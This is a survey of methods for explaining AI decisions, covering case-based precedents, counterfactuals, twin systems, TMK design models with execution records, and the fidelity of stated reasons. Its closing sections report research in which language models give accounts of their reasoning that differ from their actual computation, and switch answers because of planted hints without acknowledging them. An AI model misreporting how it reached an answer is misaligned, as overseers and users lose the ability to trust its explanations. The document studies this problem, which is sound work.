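In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues proposed choosing precedents that lie between the new case and the decision boundary (the line at which the prediction changes), instead of choosing them by similarity. They observed that such cases are more convincing.

Cummins and Bridge illustrate the idea with a conversation in a bar. A woman tells her friend that he has drunk too much to drive and wants to persuade him with the case of someone who was prosecuted. A man of the same weight who had eaten as little and drunk as much would be a good example. A man who had drunk less and was still over the limit would be better, because the friend is even more likely to be over it. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument.

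Suppose the friend has drunk six units of alcohol, and a program has records of three men who match him in every other respect:

| Units drunk | Breath test | Difference from the friend | Support for "over the limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Over | 1 | Weak, because this man drank more |
| 5 | Over | 1 | Strong, because this man drank less |
| 3 | Under | 3 | None |

A similarity measure that considers only the size of the difference ranks the men who drank five and seven units equally. Doyle and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, explanation utility, to choose the case they show. It is zero for any past case whose outcome differs from the prediction. For the others, it is

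Exp(X, Q) = Σ wₐ × expₐ(X, Q) / Σ wₐ

where expₐ depends on the direction of the difference as well as its size. When the prediction is "over", it is high for people who drank less than the friend and low for people who drank more. It also declines gently as the gap grows, so the program does not choose someone with whom he has little in common. When the prediction is "under", the preference reverses. In a small test, an expert preferred the case chosen in this way to the nearest neighbour in eight comparisons out of nine, and the exception was a nearest neighbour identical to the query.

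Someone has to define expₐ for every attribute and every outcome. The drinkers have five attributes and two outcomes, so they require ten definitions. KLEOR, Cummins and Bridge's method, avoids this work by using ordinary similarity twice. It finds the most similar case with a different outcome, the "nearest miss", and then finds the case most similar to that miss among those with the predicted outcome. Here the nearest miss is the man who drank three units. Of the two men over the limit, the one who drank five is more similar to him, so KLEOR picks the same precedent as a person would.

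In real data, the case closest to the miss may belong to a separate group on the far side of it, so one version of KLEOR accepts only cases that are more similar to the query than the miss is. Another compares attributes one by one and selects the case with the most values on the query's side of the miss. The miss itself may also be an outlier, such as a person under the limit surrounded by people over it. KLEOR therefore ignores any miss that lies between the query and the nearest case with the predicted outcome.

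Cummins and Bridge tested these methods on data from 127 people breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. They repeatedly divided the data into 85 past cases and 42 new ones. Doyle's method found no suitable case for 5 per cent of the predictions, and the versions of KLEOR found none for 20 to 41 per cent. When a method failed, it showed the nearest case with the predicted outcome instead. No version of KLEOR chose the same case as Doyle's method more than 6 per cent of the time, although all the methods are meant to choose cases near the boundary. Staff and students who compared the results usually preferred KLEOR's choices, but Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the hand-made definitions in their copy of Doyle's method may have been wrong for this subject.

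Looking near the boundary also increases the risk of choosing a case with the wrong outcome. If a faulty breathalyser put a man over the limit after two units, his case would seem an unusually strong precedent for everyone who drank more. The risk is especially high for KLEOR because it picks the most extreme case that meets its conditions. Cummins and Bridge suggest it could instead pick the eligible case closest to the query, which would make the argument weaker but safer.

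### Evidence for and against the decision

A precedent may support a decision overall even if some of its details count against that decision. The man who was over the limit after five units might have eaten less than the friend, which would partly explain his result. The friend could reasonably object that a good dinner will protect him.

McSherry's program ProCon addresses this problem by showing which features of a case support the conclusion and which count against it. As Nugent and Cunningham describe it, ProCon learns which way each feature points from all the stored cases, using a Naive Bayes model, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of the people over the limit had eaten nothing, compared with 30 per cent of those under it. An empty stomach is then evidence for "over". If 10 per cent of the people over the limit and 40 per cent of those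 under it had eaten a full meal, a full meal is evidence against "over".

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a program that advises doctors on patients with bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children. The program supports each recommendation with similar past cases, a text about their relevant aspects and an estimate of its confidence. According to Doyle's *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, the text can also mention ways a past case may be unsuitable as a precedent. The Kern Medical Center in California used and evaluated the program during its bronchiolitis season.

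The weakness of ProCon's approach is that it uses one model to describe every case. Nugent and Cunningham note that blood alcohol rises for a while after a person stops drinking, as the body absorbs the alcohol, and then falls. An extra half-hour is therefore evidence of a higher level for one person and a lower level for another. A model that always counts extra time as evidence of a higher level, or always of a lower one, will mislead some users, even if it is right on average.

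### The nearest case with a different outcome

KLEOR uses the nearest miss only as a guide to another case, but a program can also show the miss itself. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) calls such a miss a counterfactual case because it shows how the outcome might have been different. In the paper's example, an app predicts that a man who weighs 80 kg and has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A man who was otherwise the same but took an hour and a half to drink the six units was under it.

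The course agent's case base also contains a counterfactual. The client who took B asked for SQL and Python, so that request differs from the current one only in statistics and data visualisation. The manager can infer that these two skills decided the recommendation. If the counterfactual differed in six skills, she couldn't tell which of them mattered, which is why Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good only if it differs from the query in one or two features. They base this limit on psychological research into how people learn categories, and have not tested it on explanations.

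They also say that the drinking example gives the man something he can act on, because he could be under the limit if he stopped drinking for 30 minutes, but the case doesn't show this. The other man spread the same six units over a longer period, which the first man can no longer do. If his body is still absorbing alcohol, his level could even rise during that half hour. A counterfactual case shows that two people who differed in some way also had different outcomes, but the user needs causal knowledge to turn that into advice.

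Good counterfactuals are also hard to find. Keane and Smyth compared cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary in 20 datasets that researchers often use to test CBR. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed in only one or two features. The share of individual cases with a good counterfactual is somewhat higher, because each case needs only one suitable partner among many. But in the five datasets they studied further, it was still only about 11 per cent, even after they treated nearly equal numbers as equal.

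Keane and Smyth therefore generate new counterfactuals by copying the pattern of existing ones. Suppose the app has to explain its prediction for a man who weighs 76 kg and also drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach.

1. The program looks for the most similar person who already has a good counterfactual. Here it finds the 80 kg man, whose counterfactual differs only in the time spent drinking.
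2. It keeps the new man's weight, gender, meal and units, and copies the hour and a half from the counterfactual.
3. It asks the app to classify this invented person. If the answer is "under", the program has its counterfactual.
4. If the answer is still "over", it tries the drinking times of other real people who were under the limit, starting with those most similar to the new man, until the prediction changes or it runs out of people.

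The copying steps raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from about 11 per cent to just over 40 per cent, and the further search raised it to just under 94 per cent. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, the share rose from 6 per cent to almost 90 per cent.

With this improvement, however, the counterfactual is no longer a precedent, because each of its values comes from a real case but nobody has observed the combination. Its outcome is the app's prediction, so it can show what would change the app's answer but not that the answer is right. The combination may also be impossible. Keane and Smyth expect their counterfactuals to be more plausible than those from methods that alter features at random, but they measured only how close the new cases were to the originals.

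### Finding cases for a system that does not reason from them

Neural networks and many other systems learn from past cases but do not look them up when they make a decision. Showing a similar case from the training data therefore helps explain the system only if the case is chosen using the factors that affected the system's answer.

Leake argues that users need this tie to trust the system, but that a case can help them trust one answer without it. A program can also explain why the retrieved case is relevant, whether or not the tie exists.

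Nugent and Cunningham create the connection by experimenting on the system. Their program slightly changes the query's attributes, one at a time, and records the system's prediction after each change. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the altered cases closest to the query. The coefficients estimate how strongly, and in which direction, each attribute affects the prediction near the query. The coefficient for time, for example, would be positive for a person whose alcohol level is still rising and negative for someone whose level is falling.

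The program uses the size of each coefficient as a weight when it searches for a precedent. Suppose all attributes are scaled from 0 to 1, and the program finds that units drunk matter four times as much as body weight for a particular query. One past drinker differs from the query by 0.2 in units and has the same body weight. A second differs by 0.3 in body weight and drank the same number of units. The first drinker is closer without weights, but the weighted distances are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for the first and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for the second. The program therefore shows the second drinker, who matches the query in units drunk, the attribute that had more influence on the system's decision.

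The method works with any system that can answer queries, but it needs a new set of experiments for each explanation. Poché and colleagues consider it unsuitable for explaining large numbers of decisions or for inputs with very many attributes, such as images.

In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) place this work in a family of "twin systems". A neural network makes the predictions, and a separate case-based reasoning system explains them using the same data and weights taken from the network. If the network predicts the price of a house, its twin retrieves houses that are similar in the features the network relies on, along with their known prices. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fitted their definition, describing 21 systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined included adequate user tests of whether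 the cases helped.

These systems differ mainly in how they obtain the weights. Shin and colleagues in South Korea, who built some of the earliest twins around 1999, tried a measure called sensitivity. It sets one attribute to zero in every training case and averages the change in the network's prediction *f*:

wₐ = (1/n) Σ |f(x) − f(x with a = 0)|

If removing a house's size changes the predicted price by £80,000 on average, and removing the number of rooms changes it by £20,000, size gets four times the weight. But these weights are the same for every house. The Korean group later found that weights tailored to each query retrieved better cases, although their method of calculating these weights could not explain an already trained network.

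In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed comparing cases by the values they produce in the network's hidden layer. Two patients would count as similar if these values were similar, even if their records looked different. This comparison is closer to how the network processes cases, but a doctor may find it harder to see what the patients have in common.

A later method by Kenny and Keane, which Poché and colleagues call COLE, compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the network's prediction. Suppose a network values three houses at £65,000 above the average. For the house being explained, size adds £60,000 and location adds £5,000. They add £58,000 and £7,000 for the second house, and £10,000 and £55,000 for the third. COLE would retrieve the second house, because the network valued it highly for nearly the same reasons. The quality of the match depends on the method that estimates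 the contributions, and researchers have questioned whether such methods capture what happens inside a network.

Twins can also help explain mistakes. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieves training images that look like a 6 but are labelled 0. These give a developer a likely source of the error to investigate, although only a further test could confirm that those images caused it.

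Poché and colleagues describe a problem that better weights do not solve. The retrieved case can be the right one and still mislead the user about why the network matched it. If two objects are both red and round, for example, a person may assume that the network matched them by colour when it used their shape.

### Networks that use prototypes

Some developers avoid the separate twin by building examples into the network. As Poché and colleagues explain, ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored prototypes. During training, the network ties each prototype to a patch of a real training image, so a person can look at the prototype.

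ProtoPNet measures how strongly parts of a new image resemble each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class. In a simplified example, a network has a muzzle and a paw as prototypes for dogs and an ear as its only prototype for cats. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 and all the weights are 1, the scores are 1.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". The network can then display the muzzle and the paw beside the matching parts of the new image. Unlike the cases that a twin retrieves, these prototypes were used to calculate the scores.

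ProtoTree, a later design, arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch, the similarity between the image and one prototype determines which way the image goes. The whole tree shows how the network classifies images in general, and the path an image takes through the tree explains how that image was classified.

These networks also have the problem of the red, round object, because a similarity of 0.9 may come from the colour of a muzzle or from its shape. Nauta and colleagues developed a method that alters the hue, shape or another characteristic of an image and measures the change in the similarity score. If the score drops when the hue changes but not when the shape does, the explainer can add that colour was the reason for the match.

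### Cases for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also reason from cases if they read similar past episodes before responding, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes. A course agent of this kind might retrieve the episode in which the company asked for SQL, statistics, data visualisation and reporting, read that course A worked well, and recommend A again. It could then show the manager that episode.

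This precedent is a better candidate for explaining the recommendation than one found later by searching the training data, because the model had it in its context when it answered. But the model might have recommended A anyway, and an explainer would have to rerun the request without the precedent to find out.

Such an agent may be less able than a traditional CBR system to explain why it retrieved a case. Many memory systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An embedding score has no separate entries for SQL or Python, so the agent cannot break it down as myCBR does with the attributes of a car. A developer could calculate that two requests share three of five skills and show the manager that figure. It would help her judge whether the precedent is relevant, but the agent would not have used it to retrieve the episode.

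The episodes that help an agent work well may also differ from those that best explain its decision. If the four most similar clients all took A, they give the model a consistent example to follow. But the manager might learn more from the client who wanted SQL and Python and took B, or from one who needed Python even more than she does and was still satisfied with A. An explainer could search the memory again for these cases, as long as it presents them as further evidence and not as the agent's reasons.

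To show the cases the agent actually used, the developer has to record which episodes it retrieved for each decision. The memory grows with every task, so the same search may return one client on Monday and a different one on Friday. An explainer that repeated the search on Friday could support Monday's recommendation with a client who first contacted the company after the agent made it.

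## Using a design model and decision records together

The simplest reason to combine a design model with decision records is that each supplies what the other lacks. A description of the agent's method explains what the agent does with cases, but not which cases it used in a particular decision. A list of the episodes the agent retrieved identifies those cases, but means little to someone who does not know the method. A stronger reason is that a program with both can compare what the agent did with what its developers meant it to do.

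A group at Georgia Tech built a program like this in the 1990s. *Explanatory Interface in Interactive Design Environments* (Goel, Gómez de Silva Garza and colleagues, 1996) describes Interactive Kritik, an interface to Kritik3, a program that designs simple physical devices such as electrical circuits and heat exchangers. An engineer specifies what a device should do, and Kritik3 adapts an old design to do it. Interactive Kritik then shows how Kritik3 arrived at the design and how the device works.

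### One language for the reasoning and one for the device

Interactive Kritik describes Kritik3's reasoning in terms of tasks, methods and knowledge (TMK), and the devices with structure-behaviour-function (SBF) models. The paper's example is a circuit that produces light. The structure part of its SBF model lists the components, such as the battery, switch and bulb, and how they connect. The function part specifies the input (electricity at 10 volts) and output (light at 9 lumens). The behaviour part gives the causal steps between them. In one step, the light rises from 0 to 9 lumens. A note on that step attributes the change to the bulb and makes it conditional on electricity flowing through the bulb.

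These parts refer to one another, so an engineer can start from the circuit's function and click through to the behaviour that achieves it and then to the component responsible.

Suppose, to invent an episode, that an engineer asks for a circuit that produces 18 lumens. Kritik3's method is case-based reasoning, which it divides into four subtasks:

| Subtask | What it takes and produces | In this episode |
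|---|---|---|
| Problem elaboration | Turns the desired function into probes for searching the case memory | Probes for a device that produces light of 18 lumens |
| Case retrieval | Uses the probes to find the best match | The 9-lumen circuit |
| Design adaptation | Turns the best match and the desired function into a new SBF model | The same circuit with a stronger battery |
| Case storage | Adds the new model to the memory | The 18-lumen circuit, filed under its function |

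Kritik3 divides adaptation into three subtasks. It first computes the difference between the old circuit's function and the required one, here 9 lumens against 18. It then uses the old circuit's SBF model to diagnose possible causes of the difference, working back from the light to the bulb and the battery. Finally, it repairs the design by changing either the bulb or the battery.

Interactive Kritik shows the state of the reasoning before and after each subtask, along with the design at that point. Goel and colleagues argue that this gives meaning to terms that would otherwise be abstract. For example, "possible fault" refers to a battery the engineer can see on the screen.

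The engineer can also ask why Kritik3 retrieved that circuit. Kritik3 stores its cases in a tree organized by function, and its trace records the probe, the branches it followed, the matches it made and their results. From the TMK model alone, the engineer could learn only that Kritik3 searches the tree for the best match.

Two of Interactive Kritik's developers called such a record a meta-case. Unlike Kritik3's ordinary cases, which describe devices, a meta-case describes one episode of Kritik3's own problem solving in the language of its TMK model. It explains the decisions in that episode but only partly justifies the result. For instance, it can show that the 9-lumen circuit was the best match, but the engineer needs the SBF model to see how the new circuit would produce 18 lumens.

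Other design programs kept records too. Jack Mostow's BOGART, which used derivational analogy, gave designers a record of its goals, operators and rules of thumb. Goel and colleagues considered this too low-level for human designers, especially novices, and hypothesized that TMK was at the right level. They had not formally evaluated Interactive Kritik with users, and claimed only that it showed their ideas were computationally feasible.

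### Filling in the course agent's design model

The invented course agent shows what a meta-case adds. Suppose its developers give it a second method for catalogues that do not list skills: the agent finds the most similar past request and recommends the course taken by the company that made it. The design model then contains two methods, and only a record can show which one the agent used.

| Part of the TMK model | What holds for every run | What the meta-case adds |
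|---|---|---|
| Task: recommend a course | Takes a request and a catalogue, and returns one course | Request: SQL, statistics, data visualisation, Python. Catalogue: A and B. Returned: A |
| "Given" condition | The request names at least one skill | It named four |
| Method | Compare by coverage, or use a past request if the catalogue does not list skills | Compare by coverage, because both entries listed skills |
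| Subtask: score a course | Requested skills covered ÷ requested skills | A: 3/4 = 0.75. B: 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Subtask: pick the highest | Returns the course with the highest score | Received 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B, and returned A |
| "Makes" condition | No course scores higher than the one returned | 0.75 ≥ 0.50, so the condition holds |

An explainer could use this table to tell the manager: "I recommended A because it covers three of your four skills and B covers two. I compare courses this way whenever the catalogue lists their skills. I did not look at what other companies took." The explainer needs the record for the first sentence and both the record and the design model for the last, because an ordinary log has no entry for a method the agent did not use.

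The TMK model also helps organise a long record. If the catalogue held 500 courses, the meta-case would contain 500 scores, but they would all belong to one subtask, which the explainer could summarise in a sentence. Some related evidence suggests that this structure helps. In *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, the largest gains from structured TMK models were in explaining how a problem breaks down into parts, although the explanations covered skills taught in a course, not an agent's decisions.

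### Checking a run against the design

The combination is most useful when something has gone wrong. Take the bug that made the course agent pick the course with the lowest score. The meta-case would show that it returned B, and a program could test the "makes" condition:

score(B) ≥ score(A), or 0.50 ≥ 0.75, which is false.

The program could then test each subtask. Both scores agree with the formula, so the scoring worked. "Pick the highest" received the right scores and returned the wrong course, so the fault is in that subtask.

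The bug that removed Python from the request before scoring is harder to find because the agent still returns the course with the higher score, which satisfies the "makes" condition. But the meta-case shows four skills going into the main task and three into the scoring subtask, while the design model specifies that both use the same request. An ordinary log might contain both lists, but it wouldn't show that they should match.

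These checks cover only what the design model describes. Suppose someone adds code that runs before the agent loads the catalogue and drops colleges that have not paid a fee. The meta-case would record a shorter catalogue and pass every test. The risk is greatest when people write the design model separately from the program, as they did for AskJill and SAMI.

Murdock (2000), in *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution*, describes a closer connection. His system SIRRINE runs agents directly from their TMK models, so an agent is less likely to differ from its description. When an agent needs a new capability, SIRRINE analyses the trace of its execution to find the part to change, then changes it. Because SIRRINE could make only very limited changes, Murdock also built REM, which combines the models with planning and reinforcement learning. In one experiment, REM took a program that planned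 how to disassemble devices and inverted its method to produce a method for assembling them. From the model alone, REM could get only an incomplete version of the new method, which it completed by running the program repeatedly and learning from the results.

Murdock and Goel (2008) developed this work further in *Meta-Case-Based Reasoning*, which presents REM as a way for agents with models of themselves to adapt as their requirements change. Its purpose is self-improvement rather than explanation to users, but it is relevant here because adaptation tests a diagnosis more severely than a reader can. A reader may accept an explanation that blames the wrong step, but changing that step is unlikely to fix the agent.

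### What researchers built afterwards

When the same laboratory returned to explaining agents to their users, it kept the design model but not the decision records. Both AskJill papers leave the episodic part for future work, and in the 2021 paper Goel and colleagues name their own meta-cases as a precedent for it.

In their 2024 paper on Ask-TMK, *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, Sushri, Dass and colleagues went a step further in theory. They hypothesized that an agent with a TMK model could explain how it works in general. They also hypothesized that it could process a particular input through the model, construct a trace and explain the result from that trace. This second hypothesis is essentially the idea behind the meta-case.

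But their pipeline does not build a trace, and they call their test questions "high-level, non-context-dependent". The developer's good ratings therefore support the first hypothesis but are not evidence for or against the second.

SAMI, the agent that introduces online students to one another, has since come closer. Preston de Miranda and colleagues describe their 2025 version as having episodic self-explanation, but it looks up facts about the students rather than the steps of the matching. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version that explains how it corrects a mistake. By then, SAMI had run for ten semesters and served more than 11,000 users, who often asked for changes to what it had stored about them. In the paper's example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI takes Seoul as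 his current location and recommends people on that basis. When he objects, SAMI finds the source of the misreading, changes the entry to Atlanta and explains the revision step by step.

This explanation concerns one user and one error, but the student had to notice the error and supply the right answer. The steps he sees are those of the correction. A student who has not noticed an error and asks why SAMI chose a particular classmate would still need a record of the matching.

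*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) explains language-model agents from their logs alone, without a design model, so that the method works for agents of different designs. Its program divides the user's goal into requirements. For each requirement at each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it, and whether anything the agent received from outside, such as a search result, supports it. If a course agent recommended A for its statistics teaching without any evidence that A taught statistics, the program would label that requirement "ungrounded".

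A language model proposes these entries and must cite the part of the log that supports each one. Fixed rules then discard entries without valid support and assign the labels. To test the method, human annotators filled in the same kind of report for 32 logs. The method reproduced on average 90 per cent of their entries for one agent, 84 per cent for a second and 64 per cent for a third. The third agent's logs did not show its tool calls explicitly, which may partly explain the lower figure. When the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, it reproduced less than 8 per cent of the annotators' entries for the first agent. The scoring was equally strict in both cases, with one wrong detail making an entry count as an error, so the fixed rules and required citations seem to matter a great deal.

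Vineis and colleagues take their requirements from the user's goal, so their program can detect when an agent acted without evidence but not when it departed from its design. If the course agent had ranked courses by price and then correctly cited A's catalogue entry, each skill requirement that A meets would be supported by evidence. The report would not show that the developers had specified ranking by coverage instead.

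Interactive Kritik answered questions about a particular decision by using a trace of the processing together with a model of the method. None of these recent systems does this, though there is no obvious technical barrier to building one that does for language-model agents. One of the agents in Vineis and colleagues' study repeatedly plans, acts and reflects, and a TMK method with three states could describe that loop. A program could then check a log for a missing reflection step. It could not check what happens inside the language model at each step in the same way, because no comparable description of that exists.

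### Which knowledge each question needs

Whether a system needs both sources depends on what people ask:

| Question | Example | From the design model | From the decision record | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | What is a coverage score? | The definition | Nothing | Nothing |
| How does it work? | How do you choose courses? | The task, its methods and the order of steps | Nothing | Nothing |
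| Why this? | Why did you recommend A? | The rule for choosing | The request, the scores and the method used | Nothing |
| Why not that? | Why not B? | The rule for choosing | B's score, or the point at which B dropped out | The catalogue at the time, if the agent never considered B |
| What if? | What if Python counted three times as much? | The scoring rule, in a form a program can run | The original inputs, which the explainer then changes | Nothing |
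| Has this happened before? | Has another company asked for these skills? | What counts as similar | The present request | A case base with outcomes |
| Why is that the rule? | Why coverage and not price? | The reason, if the developers wrote it down | Nothing | Evidence about which courses serve companies well |

The last question shows that a design model and a decision record can both be complete and still not contain the reason for a rule, as with MYCIN and tetracycline.

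*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) provides a more detailed, machine-readable scheme of this kind. It covers nine types of explanation and specifies what a system needs to offer each one. For example, a trace-based explanation needs a record of the system's steps, and a case-based one needs a similar earlier case. In the main example, a doctor asks, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The system answers by combining a fact about one patient, whose high blood sugar shows that Drug A is not enough, with a guideline that favors Drug B. Explaining the contrast therefore takes both general and specific knowledge, although the general part comes from medicine and not from the system's design.

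Their study with clinicians also suggests that people want more than answers about the system. After consulting three diabetes specialists, they built a prototype and watched clinicians use it on a complex case. More than half the time, the clinicians needed explanations that drew on everyday clinical experience or the patient's wider circumstances. Neither a TMK model nor a meta-case would normally contain this information.

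### Deciding what a "why" question is about

A system that can draw on several sources for an explanation has to choose between them, and a "why" question gives little guidance about which to use. A manager who asks "Why did you recommend A?" may be new to the agent and want to know its rule. She may have expected B and want a comparison, or she may already know the rule and doubt that it is sensible.

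Ask-TMK shows how a system can settle this by default. Its classifier has one class for questions about methods, one for all other questions about VERA and one for questions it cannot answer. A learner who asks "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" can therefore only get an answer based on the general model or a refusal. A better classifier would not help, because the system has no stored run to consult. Ask-TMK also instructs its language model to treat each question as unrelated to earlier ones, so the learner could not clarify her question with a follow-up.

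The 2025 version of SAMI separates questions whose answers stay the same from those whose answers depend on the student. Wording often helps to tell them apart. "Why do you recommend...?" suggests a habit, while "Why did you recommend A to us?" suggests one decision. But a manager who asks the general question "Why do you ignore Python?" has probably just seen a recommendation without it.

The situation can therefore be a better guide to the type of explanation needed than the wording of the question. In one of Chari and colleagues' examples, the system has just ranked several medications, and the ontology uses that fact to select a contrastive explanation. They planned a service that would learn to choose the type of explanation from the user's question and the state of the system, but left it for future work.

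Mistakes in routing are easy to miss because an answer at the wrong level may still be true. If the manager asks how the agent chooses courses and hears that it chose A because A teaches statistics and data visualisation, she may conclude that the agent favours those subjects. She would then predict the wrong result for a company that wants only Python. If she asks why coverage is a good basis for choosing, the answer that A had the highest score only repeats the rule she is questioning.

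A general answer to a specific question can do more harm. Suppose the bug has removed Python from her request, and she asks why the agent recommended A. If the explainer replied that the agent chooses the course that covers the largest share of the requested skills, she would think the agent had taken Python into account. An explainer without a record of the run should tell her that it can describe only how the agent usually chooses.

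When a record exists, the safest reply to an ambiguous "why" is probably to explain the specific decision first, then add the rule in one sentence. A manager who wanted only the rule has to read for just a few extra seconds. The explainer can also begin with "For this request" or "In general" to show her which question it is answering, so she can ask again if she meant the other.

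## Whether the explanation reports what caused the decision

An explainer that begins with "For this request" shows the manager which question it is answering, but the answer can still be wrong about what caused the decision. The fidelity of an explanation is how accurately it reports that cause. Design models, decision records and precedents can all lack fidelity, and they tend to do so in different ways.

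Suppose the catalogue also lists course C, which covers all four skills the company wants and costs £2,400. After the developers wrote the agent's design model, a colleague added a filter that removes every course above £2,000 before scoring. Course C would have scored 4/4 = 1.00, against 0.75 for A, but the agent never scores it and recommends A. The manager has seen C in the catalogue and asks why the agent recommended A.

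| Source of the answer | Answer | Does it reveal the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Design model | "I recommend the course in the catalogue with the highest score." | No. It implies that no course scored above A |
| Record that starts after the filter | "I compared A and B, and A scored higher." | No, though the absence of C is a clue |
| Record that includes the filter | "I removed C because it costs more than £2,000, then chose A over B." | Yes |
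| Precedent | "A company with similar needs took A and was pleased with it." | No |

The answer from the design model is false. The answers from the precedent and the shorter record are true but leave out the cause. A precedent in which a company with the same four skills took C before the filter existed might have suggested to the manager that something had changed, but a program looking for cases that support A would pass over it. Replaying the decision with a lower price for C could also expose the filter, provided that the replay included the filter and somebody thought of changing the price.

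### When an approximate design model is good enough

A supporter of design models can reply that no useful explanation reports every cause. Tim Miller argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not explaining, because most lay users cannot interpret the chain. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so an explainer needs only the difference between the two. The separate self-model he recommends can therefore be approximate. It would also record events, such as an image classifier detecting a certain property, so it is closer to a design model combined with a decision record than to a user guide.

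His point about contrast gives a way to judge an approximation, which is acceptable if whatever it omits made no difference between the options being compared. Courses A and B both cost less than £2,000, so the outdated design model still correctly explains why A beat B, and it fails only when someone asks about C.

A high average accuracy can hide such failures. Suppose the filter changes the recommendation for 10 of 200 requests, so the design model describes 95 per cent of the decisions correctly. People are more likely to ask about results that surprise them. If half of the affected managers ask for an explanation, and a tenth of the others do, the explainer answers 5 + 19 = 24 questions. Five of those answers, or 21 per cent, are false. An approximation may therefore be unsuitable for handling complaints even if it works well for introducing the agent to new users.

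Checking each run against the design can catch this kind of error, but only if the check uses a copy of the catalogue from outside the agent. Applying the written rule to that copy would give C, which shows that the design model is out of date but not what has changed.

### Logged operations and stated reasons

A decision record can stay accurate when the design changes, because software writes the entries as it carries out the steps. This advantage applies only to logged operations, such as a search and the courses it returned. Many records also contain stated reasons, which may not match the process that produced the decision. Even the simple course agent's record gave a reason, "No other course scored as high." If the developers attached that sentence to every recommendation as fixed text, it would appear in this run too, even though the agent never scored C.

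The difference matters more for an agent built on a language model. Suppose such an agent has no price filter, reads the entries for all three courses with their prices, recommends A and writes, "A covers most of what they need." That is true, but C covers everything they need, and nobody can tell from the log whether the model recommended A over C because of C's price.

A model's account of its own method can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the first path put the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gave a last digit of 5, only 95 would fit. Yet when asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school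 method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, its explanation and its answer came from different things it had learned, and it was not hiding anything. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and also found something unlike the school method. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that they add two numbers by manipulating the helices.

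Stated reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal activity that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the suggested number.

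The researchers also tested whether a step mattered by changing it inside the model. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had used the intermediate step. This is stronger evidence than finding no trace of a calculation, which the method could have missed because it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort, and an agent's log can run to many thousands of words.

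### How often models mention a hint

Researchers can test stated reasons on a larger scale without looking inside the model. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this method to 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. All 12 were open-weight, so anyone can download them. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Five types added text to the question, and the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times after these hints were added. Young then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched the reasoning for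 telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
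| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Sonnet's count, in three cases out of ten the written reasoning left out a factor that had apparently changed the answer. The models acknowledged such factors at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate, and two models with 32 billion parameters each differed by almost 25 percentage points.

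These figures are less exact than they look. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have been due to chance. The two procedures also disagreed widely about the professor, probably because the phrase search counted any mention of him, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the model relied on him. A model could write that a professor favours answer C, claim to work the problem out independently and then choose C. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs to know.

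Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A developer who stores only the final answers would lose most of the mentions of the hint.

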